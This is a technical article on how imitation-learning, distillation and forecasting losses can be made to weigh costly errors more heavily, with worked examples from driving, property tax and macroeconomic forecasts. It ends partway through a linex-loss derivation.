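# Encoding asymmetric costs of error into imitation and distillation objectives

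## What a training loss says about the cost of mistakes

Imitation learning trains a policy, a rule for picking an action in each situation, to choose the actions an expert demonstrated. A driving system can learn this way from logs of human trips, so nobody has to write a formula for good driving. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, reduces the task to predicting what the expert did in each situation. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) describes it as the dominant method when only past demonstrations are available. Language models write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and they are first trained to predict the next token of existing text. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) treats this training as a special case of behaviour cloning, with the text so far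 as the situation and the next token as the action.

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Usually the teacher is large and the student takes less compute to run. A teacher can also give a richer target than a log of human driving, because it can supply its probability for every action it might have taken, while the log records only the action the driver took.

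Imitation and distillation both need a loss function, a formula that turns the difference between the model's output and the target into a single number. Training adjusts the model to make that number smaller. If two mistakes get the same number, training penalizes them equally, even if one is a nuisance and the other kills somebody. Common loss functions have this flaw, though not all for the same mistakes.

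### Where harm drops out of the common losses

Squared error, the square of the difference between prediction and target, is the usual loss when the output is a quantity, such as the position of a car two seconds from now. A plan that puts the car 2 metres ahead of where the human driver was has a loss of 4, and so does a plan that puts it 2 metres behind. Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *DriveDPO* that in emergency braking, running ahead of the human's path risks hitting the vehicle in front, while lagging behind it tends to be safe. Squared error is symmetric, meaning that it penalizes errors of equal size equally, whatever their direction or consequences.

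The harm an error causes depends on the surroundings as well as the error's direction. In the same paper's overtaking example, a small sideways deviation from the human path takes the car out of its lane and into a collision, but squared error gives it only a small penalty. Penalizing deviations in one direction more heavily would not fix this, because the harm depends on what is beside the car at the time.

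Log loss is the usual choice when the model outputs probabilities. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what was observed or demonstrated. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.105 if the model gave the demonstrated action a probability of 0.9, 0.693 if it gave 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave 0.01.

Log loss is popular for good reasons. It is strictly proper, which means that a model gets the best expected score only by stating the true probabilities. It is also local, which means that the score depends only on the probability of the outcome that occurred. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) cites a 1979 proof by Bernardo that no other kind of proper score is local. *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (2011) specifies that this holds when there are more than two possible outcomes. With only two,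 the probability of one determines the probability of the other. Locality is nearly necessary for text, because a vocabulary of V tokens allows V^T different texts of length T, and nobody can compute a score that needs the probability of every one of them.

But locality also means that the loss doesn't depend on how harmful the other actions are. If the model gives the demonstrated action a probability of 0.9, the loss is the same however the remaining 0.1 is divided among the others.

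Distillation often uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two entire distributions. For a teacher with probabilities q and a student with probabilities p, it comes in two versions:

- forward KL = Σ q(a) log [q(a) / p(a)], an average over the teacher's distribution
- reverse KL = Σ p(a) log [p(a) / q(a)], an average over the student's distribution

Forward and reverse KL are both zero when student and teacher agree exactly and positive otherwise. Jin, Min and colleagues (2026) explain in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* that forward KL penalises a student for giving low probability to outputs that are likely under the teacher, while reverse KL penalises it for producing outputs that are unlikely under the teacher.

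Minimizing forward KL is equivalent to minimizing the student's log loss averaged over the teacher's probabilities. Song and Zheng (2026) show in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that this log loss equals forward KL plus the teacher's entropy (a measure of how spread out its probabilities are), which the student cannot change. Reverse KL is the default in on-policy distillation, where the teacher scores text the student has written, according to *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026). The choice between forward and reverse KL also affects how varied the student's outputs are, as *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) measured.

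KL divergence is asymmetric between teacher and student, and unlike log loss on a single demonstration, it depends on how the student distributes probability across all outputs. Neither version includes a term that marks which outputs are dangerous.

### Two imitators with the same loss

Suppose an expert driver meets a hazard and brakes. Two imitators trained on this driver each give braking a probability of 0.9 in this situation, but one gives the remaining 0.1 to merely slowing down and the other gives it to accelerating. Assume that braking causes no harm, slowing down causes 1 unit, and accelerating causes 1,000. Expected harm is the sum of each action's probability times its harm.

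The table adds two more imitators and the Brier score, a strictly proper score that, unlike log loss, uses the whole distribution. The Brier score equals 1 minus the sum of squared differences between the stated probabilities and the actual outcome. Lower is better for log loss, and higher is better for the Brier score.

| Imitator | Brake | Slow down | Accelerate | Log loss | Brier score | Expected harm |
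|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-down | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.105 | 0.980 | 0.1 |
| Speed-up | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.105 | 0.980 | 100 |
| Even split | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.105 | 0.985 | 50.05 |
| Hesitant | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.163 | 0.955 | 0.15 |

Slow-down and speed-up have the same log loss, but their expected harm differs by a factor of 1,000. The hesitant imitator has a higher log loss than speed-up, although it does less than a six-hundredth of the harm. The Brier score doesn't help either. It is best for the even split because it rewards spreading the leftover probability thinly, which has nothing to do with safety.

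These harm figures apply to an imitator that draws its action at random from its probabilities, as language models usually do. A planner that always took the most probable action would brake in all four rows, and the difference would appear only in situations where accelerating was most probable.

KL divergence behaves much the same way. If a teacher gives braking a probability of 0.98 and each of the other two actions 0.01, a student with 0.90 on braking, 0.09 on slowing down and 0.01 on accelerating has a forward KL of 0.061 and a reverse KL of 0.121. Swapping the student's probabilities for slowing down and accelerating leaves both divergences unchanged but raises expected harm from about 10 to about 90.

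A teacher that slows down fairly often and almost never accelerates would give the speed-up student a much worse score, so a careful teacher's probabilities do indirectly carry some information about danger. But they measure how rarely the teacher takes an action, whatever the reason. An action the teacher avoids because it is pointless can have the same tiny probability as one it avoids because it is lethal, and KL then penalizes both equally.

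### Why a perfect copy would not have this problem

An imitator that reproduced the expert's probabilities exactly would cause the same expected harm as the expert, whatever the costs of different mistakes. That exact copy is the unique optimum of every strictly proper loss. If training could reach it, all of these losses would produce the same model, and there would be no need to include costs in the training objective.

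Foster and colleagues prove something close to this, assuming mainly that the learner can represent the expert's policy. If the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, the payoff from behaviour cloning with log loss falls short of the expert's by at most order R·log|Π|/n. Here R is the range of total payoff over an episode, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, and n is the number of demonstrated episodes, so the bound shrinks with more data.

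If the worst episode costs 1,000 instead of 1, the R in that bound is 1,000 times larger, and the same guarantee requires 1,000 times as many demonstrations. The appeal to a perfect copy is therefore weakest when the costs are most unequal, even if the model could in principle represent the expert.

Often the model can't represent the expert, as may happen when a small student learns from a powerful teacher, and Rohatgi and colleagues show that the guarantee then breaks down. They measure the squared distance between the expert's and the model's distributions over complete sequences. In their bad cases, some available model has a squared distance of at most ε², but training with log loss returns one whose squared distance grows in proportion to ε² times the sequence length, until it reaches a ceiling. Any other loss that sums per-token terms also has cases where the error grows with length.

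Enough capacity does not guarantee a faithful copy either. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) distilled image classifiers into students of identical design. With a small network on handwritten digits and plenty of extra data, student and teacher agreed on over 99% of test images. Agreement was far lower with a larger network on a harder dataset, which they attributed to the difficulty of the optimisation and the choice of distillation data.

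When some error is inevitable, the training loss determines which error the model ends up with. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, compares two forecasts of an outcome that follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1. One forecast is too wide by some factor, and the other is too narrow by the same factor. Log loss gives a better score to the wide forecast, the continuous ranked probability score, popular in weather forecasting, gives a better score to the narrow one, and the spherical score rates them equal. All three are strictly proper, so a perfect forecast would get the best expected score under each, but propriety alone does not determine which imperfect forecast to use. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, use the example of a car near a cliff edge to argue that an imitation method that counts only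 agreement with the expert "may poorly trade-off inevitable mistakes".

Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, note that a distilled student model can come close to its teacher in perplexity (the exponential of average log loss per token) and still differ substantially in truthfulness and ethical judgement. They suggest that the training text contains few examples of such behaviour and that a small student devotes its limited capacity to the common patterns. Perplexity depends on the average loss over all tokens, so it barely changes when a rare kind of answer does. On small GPT-2 students, their repair method improved the ethics measure by 5 to 9%, while perplexity worsened by at most 1.56%.

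### Unfamiliar inputs

A cloned policy learns from situations the expert encountered. When it acts on its own, small errors lead it into situations the expert never encountered, where the demonstrations offer little or no guidance. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that with continuous actions, such as steering angles, error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in systems that look benign. With discrete tokens, the growth is at most polynomial. The paper also finds that sufficiently varied demonstrations can prevent the exponential growth.

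Driving research has several cases in which the closest match to the human was not the safest policy:

- The planner in *ReCogDrive* (2025), trained by imitation alone, tracked expert trajectories closely but still frequently collided or left the drivable area. One reason was averaging: where experts had taken several different paths through a turn, the model learned a path in between.
- In *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026), the training loss that gave the smallest distance from the expert's path on the nuScenes driving dataset had a collision rate of 0.12%. The paper's own safety-margin loss brought this down to 0.07%.
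- Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Lao Siji*, adapted an open-source driver-assistance model. Longer training on human logs gave the best match to recorded paths among the related variants, and also added the most at-fault failures when the policy drove in simulation.

The last result needs some care, since the test could not detect any change in the overall driving score. The three results show that distance from the expert's path is too coarse a measure to rank policies by safety once they are all fairly close to that path. They do not show that matching the expert is bad in general.

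### Bias the model, or act cautiously on its output

The missing costs can be added in two places, and one is training. A developer can change the loss so that the hesitant imitator scores better than the speed-up one, accepting a log loss of 0.163 instead of 0.105 to reduce expected harm from 100 to 0.15. The model's probabilities then can't be read as plain forecasts of what the expert will do. The hesitant imitator gives braking a probability of 0.85 in a situation where the expert brakes every time, which will mislead anyone who later takes that number as a forecast.

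The other option is to leave the training loss alone, aim for accurate probabilities, and put the caution into the rule that turns them into decisions. This depends on calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain, it rains about 80% of the time. Checking this takes a long run of forecasts. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a table, published in 1920, of 123 rain forecasts. It rained after 8 of the 15 forecasts (53%) that gave a 40 to 49% chance of rain, so the forecaster's probabilities in that range were slightly too low.

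When a model's probabilities are calibrated, a change in the costs of errors requires a new decision threshold but no change to the model. By the formula Silva Filho and colleagues give, if missing a hazard costs four times as much as a false alarm, the alarm should go off at a probability of 0.2 instead of 0.5. With poorly calibrated probabilities, the formula fails, and someone has to search for a new threshold each time the costs change.

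Another limitation is that an imitator's probabilities, even when calibrated, predict only what the expert would do, whereas a rain forecast predicts the event its user cares about. The speed-up imitator's 0.1 on accelerating is the probability that the expert would accelerate, and it includes no estimate of what would happen if the car did. A cautious rule and a cost-weighted training loss both need that estimate from another source.

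## Stating how unequal the costs are

Before writing unequal costs into a loss or a decision rule, one must name the two errors, identify who each one harms, and put a number on the cost ratio, which is the harm from one error of the worse kind divided by the harm from one error of the other kind.

Property tax is an early example. An assessor estimates what a house would sell for, and the owner pays tax on that figure. If the estimate is too low, the town collects less than it should. If it is too high, the owner pays too much and may appeal, which takes up the assessor's office's time. Hal Varian used this problem in *A Bayesian approach to real estate assessment* (1975) to introduce the linex loss. For an error Δ, meaning the estimate minus the true value, the loss is b(e^(aΔ) − aΔ − 1). When a is positive, the loss grows almost exponentially for estimates that are too high and almost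 linearly for estimates that are too low. The size of a sets how unequal the two sides are, and b only sets the scale.

### Whose costs count

The ratio depends on whose costs the assessor counts. Owners of higher-valued homes file a disproportionate share of appeals, according to *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), because they have more tax at stake and more resources to pursue a case. *Fairness Drift* (2026) found the same pattern in Chicago, where these owners also won larger reductions when they appealed. An assessor who counted only the cost of handling appeals would therefore take more care not to overvalue an expensive house than a cheap one, even if overvaluing the cheap house did its owner more harm. Appeals made little difference overall in Chicago, where the estimated fairness gain from a reform was 0.216 in both the assessor's initial values and the values used for the final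 tax bills.

The law sometimes sets the costs. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) scored AI systems in dollars on 100 income tax cases. Overstating the tax costs the user the amount overstated. Understating it substantially incurs a penalty of 20% of the underpaid amount, the rate in the US tax code. A dollar of overpayment therefore costs the user five times as much as a dollar of penalized underpayment, because the user owed the missing tax anyway. A tax authority would probably consider underpayment the worse error.

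### Asking for the ratio

Where no law sets the costs, a developer can ask someone who knows them. Cain and Janssen (1995), in *Real Estate Price Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, interviewed an estate agent who valued houses for sellers. A valuation that is too low can lose the seller money, and one that is too high can leave the house unsold for months. A serious mistake may expose the agent to a negligence claim, so the agent's own loss can exceed the error.

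The agent gave typical expected losses for a series of imagined errors, and Cain and Janssen fitted three curves to the answers: one linear on each side of zero, one quadratic on each side, and a linex curve. The table shows the losses from these curves, in thousands of dollars.

| Size of error | Linear: too low / too high | Quadratic: too low / too high | Linex: too low / too high |
|---|---|---|---|
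| $10,000 | 9.9 / 14.7 | 4.8 / 7.0 | 5.4 / 6.2 |
| $20,000 | 19.9 / 29.3 | 19.3 / 27.8 | 20.3 / 26.9 |
| $40,000 | 39.7 / 58.6 | 77.3 / 111.4 | 71.4 / 125.9 |

On the linear and quadratic curves, valuing a house too high costs a little under 1.5 times as much as valuing it too low by the same amount, whatever the size of the error. On the linex curve, the ratio rises from about 1.2 for a $10,000 error to about 1.8 for a $40,000 error. All three curves come from the same interview, and they are close at $20,000. They differ most for large errors, which matter most for safety and which an expert has seen least often. Houses in the sample sold for about $110,000 on average, so a $40,000 error would be extreme. A single ratio is therefore an adequate summary only if the ratio stays roughly constant over the errors the model is likely to make.

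*Incorporating Asymmetric Loss for Real Estate Prediction with Area-level Spatial Data* (2024) lists three ways researchers have set a, the linex asymmetry parameter: asking experts, choosing a reasonable value in advance, and searching a grid for the value with the lowest expected loss. The grid search is a bad way to state costs. With the scale parameter b fixed, linex loss shrinks towards zero as a approaches zero, so the search favours the value closest to zero, which makes the costs nearly equal whatever the real harms are.

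### Inferring the ratio from past forecasts

An expert who can't state a cost ratio may still have acted on one, and past forecasts can be used to infer it. Suppose a shop forecasts demand, and each unit of under-prediction costs it u while each unit of over-prediction costs it v. This is linlin loss, which is linear in the error with a different slope on each side of zero. Suppose also that demand exceeds the forecast 20% of the time. Raising the forecast slightly would save u per unit in those cases and cost an extra v per unit in the other 80%. If the shop's forecast already minimizes its expected cost, the expected saving equals the expected extra cost, so 0.2u = 0.8v and under-prediction costs four times as much as over-prediction. In general, the implied ratio of u to v is the share of outcomes below the forecast divided by the share above it.

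Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2002), in *Estimating Loss Function Parameters*, turned this idea into a statistical method and applied it to government deficit forecasts by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the OECD. In the IMF's current-year forecasts for Italy, Japan, the UK and the US, the deficit was smaller than predicted in 15 or 17 of 20 years, depending on the country. If the IMF was minimizing a linlin loss, it treated under-predicting a deficit as at least three times as costly as over-predicting one, which is plausible for a body that warns governments about their finances.

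Twenty observations don't determine the ratio precisely, though. Even if the yearly errors are independent, a 15 to 5 split is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any ratio from just over 1 to about 10. The estimates also differ by country. For France the errors split evenly, and for Canada they mostly went the other way, as if the IMF wanted to avoid predicting too large a deficit there. Political pressure could explain these differences, but so could a forecasting model that happened to fit some economies better than others.

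The best-known application is to the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which collects quarterly forecasts of the US economy. *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann, 2005) studied predictions of nominal output growth (growth not adjusted for inflation) from the 108 forecasters who had taken part for at least 20 quarters. 90 of them under-predicted growth on average. A rational forecaster with squared loss should have no average bias, but a standard test rejected unbiasedness at the 5% level for 29 of the 108, compared with the five or so rejections expected by chance.

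They then allowed unequal costs by using squared error with different weights for over-predictions and under-predictions. With this loss, the implied cost ratio depends on the size of the errors as well as their number. If over-predictions make up 40% of a forecaster's total absolute error, the implied cost of over-predicting is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, times that of under-predicting. For most forecasters, the share was between 30% and 50%, which corresponds to ratios between 1 and about 2.3. So a mild dislike of over-predicting growth would be enough to justify their bias.

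Some ratio can excuse any average bias, so a fair test needs more than the average. Elliott and colleagues used extra information that each forecaster had at the time, such as the previous forecast error. Each piece of information gives its own estimate of the ratio. If the forecaster used all of it well, the estimates should agree up to sampling noise, and if they disagree by too much, the test rejects rationality. The authors tried seven sets of such information:

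- With equal costs imposed, the test rejected between 19 and 56 of the 108 forecasters at the 5% level.
- With unequal costs allowed, it rejected none for four of the sets, and five and seven forecasters for two others. The set that included the change in the forecast was a possible exception.

### What the forecasters' errors leave open

Elliott and colleagues warn against concluding that the forecasters were rational all along, because the test is probably weak with so few forecasts per person. The test may also reject too rarely. With a true false-alarm rate of 5%, it should wrongly reject about five of 108 perfectly rational forecasters, yet it rejected none four times out of seven. In the deficit study's simulations, the same kind of test tended to reject less often than its nominal rate.

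It is even harder to tell whether a forecaster is deliberately cautious or incompetent. The usual tests of rationality assume squared loss, and they can miss a forecaster's mistakes when the effects of unequal costs cancel them out. In one set of calculations, a bias 3.5 standard errors from zero can be virtually undetectable if the costs are unequal enough.

Zellner (1986) had already shown in *Biased Predictors, Rationality and the Evaluation of Forecasts* how to estimate the linex asymmetry parameter from a forecaster's average error. He also gave three explanations for a nonzero average error: the period was unusual, the forecaster was irrational, or the forecaster shaded the forecast on purpose. These can't be distinguished from past errors alone. In the survey results he discussed, most forecasters had underestimated inflation and overestimated real growth, so over-predicting real growth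 would have been the less serious error. In the later study, over-predicting nominal growth was the more serious error. Both could be true, since nominal growth includes inflation. But a run of unexpectedly high inflation would also make forecasters under-predict nominal growth, even if they considered over- and under-prediction equally serious.

A separate survey that recorded where forecasters worked provides a little evidence on incentives. Elliott and colleagues rejected the combination of rationality and equal costs, at the 10% level, for 6 of 15 bank forecasters, 1 of 12 in industry and none of the 6 academics. Academics probably have the least reason to shade a forecast, so the pattern fits deliberate caution. With only 33 people, this is a hint at most, and they recommend collecting data on what the errors cost.

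An inferred ratio is therefore best used as a check on a stated one. If a safety engineer says that a missed hazard is 50 times as bad as a false alarm but has always acted as if the ratio were 3, the engineer should explain the difference before anyone trains a model on either number.

### Caution the expert has already added

In imitation learning, an expert who faces unequal costs will already have allowed for them. A model that copies a careful driver's following distance also copies the driver's safety margin, even under a symmetric loss. If the developer then penalizes short gaps more heavily than long ones, the penalty can add a second margin for the same risk.

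Suppose the distance a car needs to stop follows a bell curve with a mean of 30 metres and a standard deviation of 5. An expert who considers each metre too short four times as bad as each metre too long leaves a gap of 34.2 metres, which is enough in 80% of stops. Suppose also that the gaps recorded in demonstrations vary around 34.2 metres with a standard deviation of 3, for reasons unrelated to the distance needed. The table compares some ways of using these recorded gaps.

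| Policy | Gap (metres) | Stops that need more | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's typical gap, copied with a symmetric loss | 34.2 | 20% | 4 |
| Copied with a 4-to-1 linlin loss | 36.7 | 9% | 10 |
| Copied symmetrically, then given the expert's margin again | 38.4 | 5% | 21 |
| Copied symmetrically by a car with twice the spread in stopping distance | 34.2 | 34% | 2 |

In the second row, the developer intended a ratio of 4 and got 10. The extra caution comes entirely from the scatter in the demonstrations. If every expert had left exactly 34.2 metres and the model could fit that, a model trained with the 4-to-1 loss would also have left 34.2 metres. The amount of double counting therefore depends on how much the experts disagree, not on how dangerous a short gap is. In the third row, the developer makes a simpler mistake, treating a cautious action as a neutral forecast and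 adding a margin that the action already includes.

The last row shows why extra weighting isn't always double counting. The expert chose a margin that suited the expert's own uncertainty. A student that brakes less consistently needs a larger margin for the same protection, so copying the expert exactly makes it less cautious than the expert was. The expert's cost ratio may also be wrong. For example, a driver who fears a repair bill more than injuring a cyclist will demonstrate those priorities.

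A developer should therefore estimate how much caution the demonstrations already contain and add only the extra caution the student needs. This estimate requires data on outcomes as well as actions. For example, a log of following distances shows what drivers did, but inferring a cost ratio from it also requires knowing how much distance each driver would have needed to stop.

### When no finite ratio seems right

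For some harms, people refuse to name a ratio. Many would say that no number of needless stops is as bad as running over a pedestrian. Making the ratio infinite doesn't work, because if every action carries some tiny probability of disaster, every action has infinite expected cost, and the rule no longer ranks a careful action above a reckless one.

The common compromise is a very large finite penalty, but its expected value is hard to estimate from training episodes. Suppose a catastrophe has a probability of one in a million per episode and a penalty of 1,000,000, while ordinary reward lies between 0 and 1. The expected penalty is then 1 per episode, as large as the greatest possible reward. In 100,000 training episodes, there is a 90% chance that no catastrophe occurs and the estimated penalty is zero. If one occurs, the estimate is 10, ten times too high. Getting the estimate to within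 about 10% would take around 100 catastrophes, or 100 million episodes.

The optimisation has trouble as well:

- One catastrophic example can swamp everything else the model would have learned from the same batch. Training code often caps the size of an update to prevent this, but then a penalty of 1,000,000 may have hardly more effect than a penalty of 1,000.
- Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds a total near 1,000,000 to the nearest 0.0625, so small differences in ordinary reward disappear from the sum.
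- Many theoretical guarantees for learning from repeated trials weaken as the range of payoffs grows, just as the behaviour-cloning bound does.

Alternatively, a developer can score a policy on two separate measures instead of adding them together: the probability that it ever causes a catastrophe, and the reward it earns when it doesn't. The target is then to do as well as the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision. Ordinary reward stays between 0 and 1, and the training objective includes no exchange rate between reward and catastrophe.

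This approach needs someone who can recognise a catastrophe. During training, a reviewer looks at records of what the model observed and did, including invented ones, and marks the catastrophic ones. A record should count as catastrophic only if the model made a terrible decision in a situation it could reasonably have been expected to handle. Without the condition on the situation, avoiding every catastrophe may be impossible, because some situations will end in disaster whatever the model does. Training then repeatedly searches for situations in which the model would fail and adds records of them to the training data with a reward of −1, until the search finds no more.

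Searching every possible situation is impractical because the number of situations grows exponentially with the length of an episode. A practical version trains an adversary to look for failures, and the result depends on how well the adversary finds them. The reviewer can also fail, particularly when a capable system takes a harmful action that looks harmless to a person. The two measures are useful only if somebody can estimate the first one. Showing by ordinary testing, at 95% confidence, that the probability of a catastrophe is below one in a million per episode takes about three million episodes without a catastrophe.

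Separate measures also only postpone the trade-off, because someone eventually has to set a limit on the probability of catastrophe, and that limit implies a ratio. If tightening it from one in a million to one in ten million would reduce reward by 0.02 per episode, then a developer who declines to tighten it is treating a catastrophe as no worse than losing about 22,000 units of reward. This figure is still worth calculating, because people who can't name a ratio in the abstract can often tell when one is absurdly low.

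## How far to shift a forecast when one error costs more

How far to move a forecast away from the costlier error depends on both the cost ratio and how uncertain the outcome is. Granger (1999), in *Outline of forecast theory using generalized cost functions*, mentions catching a flight, where being ten minutes early and being ten minutes late have different costs. A traveller who would hate to miss the plane leaves early, and leaves even earlier if the traffic is unpredictable.

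The econometrician Clive Granger opened the subject in *Prediction with a Generalized Cost of Error Function* (1969, reprinted in 2001). Forecasting theory had mostly assumed squared error, for which the best forecast is the mean of the possible outcomes. Granger suggested adding a constant to the usual forecast, which he called "useful, although suboptimal".

Granger also proved that no shift is needed under certain conditions, which *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) sets out. The costs and the outcome's distribution must both be symmetric. Also, either the distribution must have a single peak or the cost must be convex, meaning that each extra unit of error costs at least as much as the one before. Symmetry alone is not enough. Suppose an outcome is close to 90 half the time and close to 110 the other half, and every error larger than 5 costs the same. Both the costs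 and the distribution are symmetric, but a forecast of 100 is always off by more than 5, while a forecast of 90 is within 5 half the time.

### The best forecast under linlin loss

Suppose each unit of under-prediction costs a and each unit of over-prediction costs b. Write y for the outcome, ŷ for the forecast and F(ŷ) for the probability that the outcome is at or below the forecast. The expected cost is

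a × (average amount by which y exceeds ŷ) + b × (average amount by which ŷ exceeds y),

where each average counts the cases with no such excess as zero.

As in the shop example, a slightly higher forecast saves a per unit when the outcome is above it and costs an extra b per unit otherwise, so the expected cost changes at the rate

bF(ŷ) − a(1 − F(ŷ)) = (a + b)F(ŷ) − a.

This is negative for low forecasts and positive for high ones, so the cost is lowest where F(ŷ) = a/(a + b). The best forecast is the a/(a + b) quantile.

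If under-prediction is nine times as costly, the best forecast is the 0.9 quantile, whatever the shape of the distribution. For a bell curve with mean µ and standard deviation σ, Christoffersen and Diebold (1997), in *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, give it as

ŷ = µ + σz, where z = Φ⁻¹(a/(a + b)).

Here Φ⁻¹ gives the quantiles of a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and z is 1.28 for the 0.9 quantile. If the mean is 100, the best forecast is 112.8 when the standard deviation is 10 and 125.6 when it is 20.

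The expected cost at the optimum is (a + b)σφ(z), where φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z. With a = 9, b = 1 and σ = 10, this is 10 × 10 × 0.1755, or 17.5. Forecasting the mean gives an expected cost of (a + b)σ/√(2π), or 39.9. The shifted forecast is too high nine times out of ten, but its expected cost is less than half that of forecasting the mean.

The table shows what happens if the true ratio is 9 but the forecaster uses another one.

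| Ratio the forecaster uses | Forecast | Expected cost at the true ratio of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no shift) | 100.0 | 39.9 |
| 4 | 108.4 | 19.6 |
| 9 | 112.8 | 17.5 |
| 19 | 116.4 | 18.5 |
| 99 | 123.3 | 23.6 |

An error of about a factor of two in the ratio adds 6 to 12% to the cost, while ignoring the asymmetry more than doubles it. This is reassuring because interviews and past forecasts give only imprecise estimates of the ratio. Even a ratio eleven times too high adds much less to the cost here than not shifting the forecast. If b is fixed and the ratio is uncertain, the forecaster should use the average of the plausible values, because expected cost is linear in a. For example, if the ratio is equally likely to be 3 or 27, the forecaster should use 15.

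### When a fixed margin is worse than none

According to Christoffersen and Diebold, Granger's constant shift applies only when the spread of the forecast errors stays the same over time and the cost depends only on the error. Economic and financial data often don't meet the first condition, because calm periods alternate with volatile ones. They showed that if the outcome is normally distributed at each moment, the best shift depends on the costs and on the variance at that moment. If the outcome isn't normally distributed, the shift can also depend on other features of the distribution, such as its skewness.

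Suppose the costs are again 9 and 1, and a forecaster who calculated the 12.8 margin when the standard deviation was 10 keeps using it.

| Standard deviation | Best forecast | Cost of best forecast | Cost with the 12.8 margin | Cost of forecasting the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 102.6 | 3.5 | 12.8 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 106.4 | 8.8 | 12.9 | 19.9 |
| 10 | 112.8 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 39.9 |
| 20 | 125.6 | 35.1 | 44.4 | 79.8 |

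When the standard deviation falls to 2, the outcome almost never gets above 112.8, so the forecast is too high by 12.8 on average and its average loss is about 12.8. Forecasting the mean gives an average loss of only 8.0, even though half of its errors are under-forecasts, which are penalized more heavily. The fixed margin becomes worse than no margin once the standard deviation drops below about 3.2, roughly a third of the value it was designed for. Christoffersen and Diebold found more generally that when volatility is low enough, the plain mean beats a forecast with a margin suited to average conditions.

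Fixed margins can still be worthwhile overall. Suppose the standard deviation is 2 half the time and 14 the other half, so that it is 10 over the whole period. The average cost is 31.9 with no margin, 19.6 with Granger's constant margin and 14.0 with a margin that follows the standard deviation, so the constant margin achieves about two thirds of the possible saving. A constant chosen to minimize average cost can't be worse on average than no margin, because zero was one of the options, but it can become worse if conditions change afterwards.

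But the protection is badly distributed. In the volatile half, 18% of outcomes exceed the forecast instead of the intended 10%, and in the calm half almost none do. A car that set its distance this way would leave more space than it needs on a dry road and too little on ice.

The second limit is the assumption that cost depends only on the error, which is false in the earlier overtaking example. The derivation still works if the forecaster knows the costs in each situation beforehand, with a different quantile for each situation. The forecaster would use the median on an empty road, where the cost ratio is 1, and the 0.99 quantile beside a cyclist, where the ratio is 99.

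The right shift is harder to work out when the cost depends on the outcome as well as the error. Gneiting considers squared error multiplied by the outcome, which makes errors count more when the outcome is large. The best forecast is then the average of the squared outcome divided by the average outcome, which equals the mean plus the variance divided by the mean. That is 101 in the running example, and it would be 125 if the standard deviation were 50. A developer who weights training examples by the size of the outcome therefore shifts the forecast upwards, even though the loss treats over- and under-prediction alike for any given outcome.

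When no formula gives the best forecast for a given cost function, Christoffersen and Diebold suggest simulating a long run of outcomes and choosing the forecasting rule with the lowest average cost. Their rule is a polynomial in the current mean and variance.

### Costs that grow faster than the error

Linlin loss adds the same penalty for the tenth metre of a shortfall as for the first, but many harms grow faster than linearly. A car that stops one metre too late may dent a bumper, while one that stops ten metres too late may kill somebody.

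One simple option is piecewise quadratic loss, the squared error with unequal weights that Elliott and colleagues also used. An under-prediction of size e costs ae² and an over-prediction costs be². At the best forecast,

a × (average amount by which y exceeds ŷ) = b × (average amount by which ŷ exceeds y).

The solution is the expectile at level a/(a + b), the same level as for the quantile. It balances the total size of the errors on each side, whereas a quantile balances their number. Newey and Powell (1987), in *Asymmetric Least Squares Estimation and Testing*, developed regression with this loss and found it much easier to compute than quantile regression.

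An expectile is a weighted mean of past outcomes. If forecasting too low is nine times as bad as forecasting too high by the same amount, one can compute the expectile by starting with a guess, giving each outcome above it a weight of 9 and each one below it a weight of 1, taking the weighted mean as the next guess, and repeating until the guess stops changing.

Asymmetric quadratic loss with the same 9 to 1 ratio raises the forecast less than linlin loss does. With a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, the 0.9 expectile is 108.6, and 19% of outcomes exceed it. Squaring adds weight to large under-predictions, but also to large over-predictions, which become common as the forecast rises. Reaching the linlin forecast of 112.8 would take a ratio of about 28 to 1. A developer who replaces linlin loss with the quadratic version and leaves the weights alone makes the model less cautious,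 perhaps without meaning to.

In the linex loss from Varian's property-tax problem, a and b are the asymmetry and scale parameters, not the two costs. Christoffersen and Diebold measure the error as e = y − ŷ, so with a positive a the loss b(e^(ae) − ae − 1) grows exponentially for under-predictions. If y follows a bell curve, the average of e^(a(y−ŷ)) is exp(a(µ − ŷ) + a²σ²/2), and raising the forecast changes the expected loss at the rate

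ab × [1 − exp(a(µ − ŷ) + a²σ²/2)].

This is zero when the exponent is zero, so the best forecast is ŷ = µ + aσ²/2.

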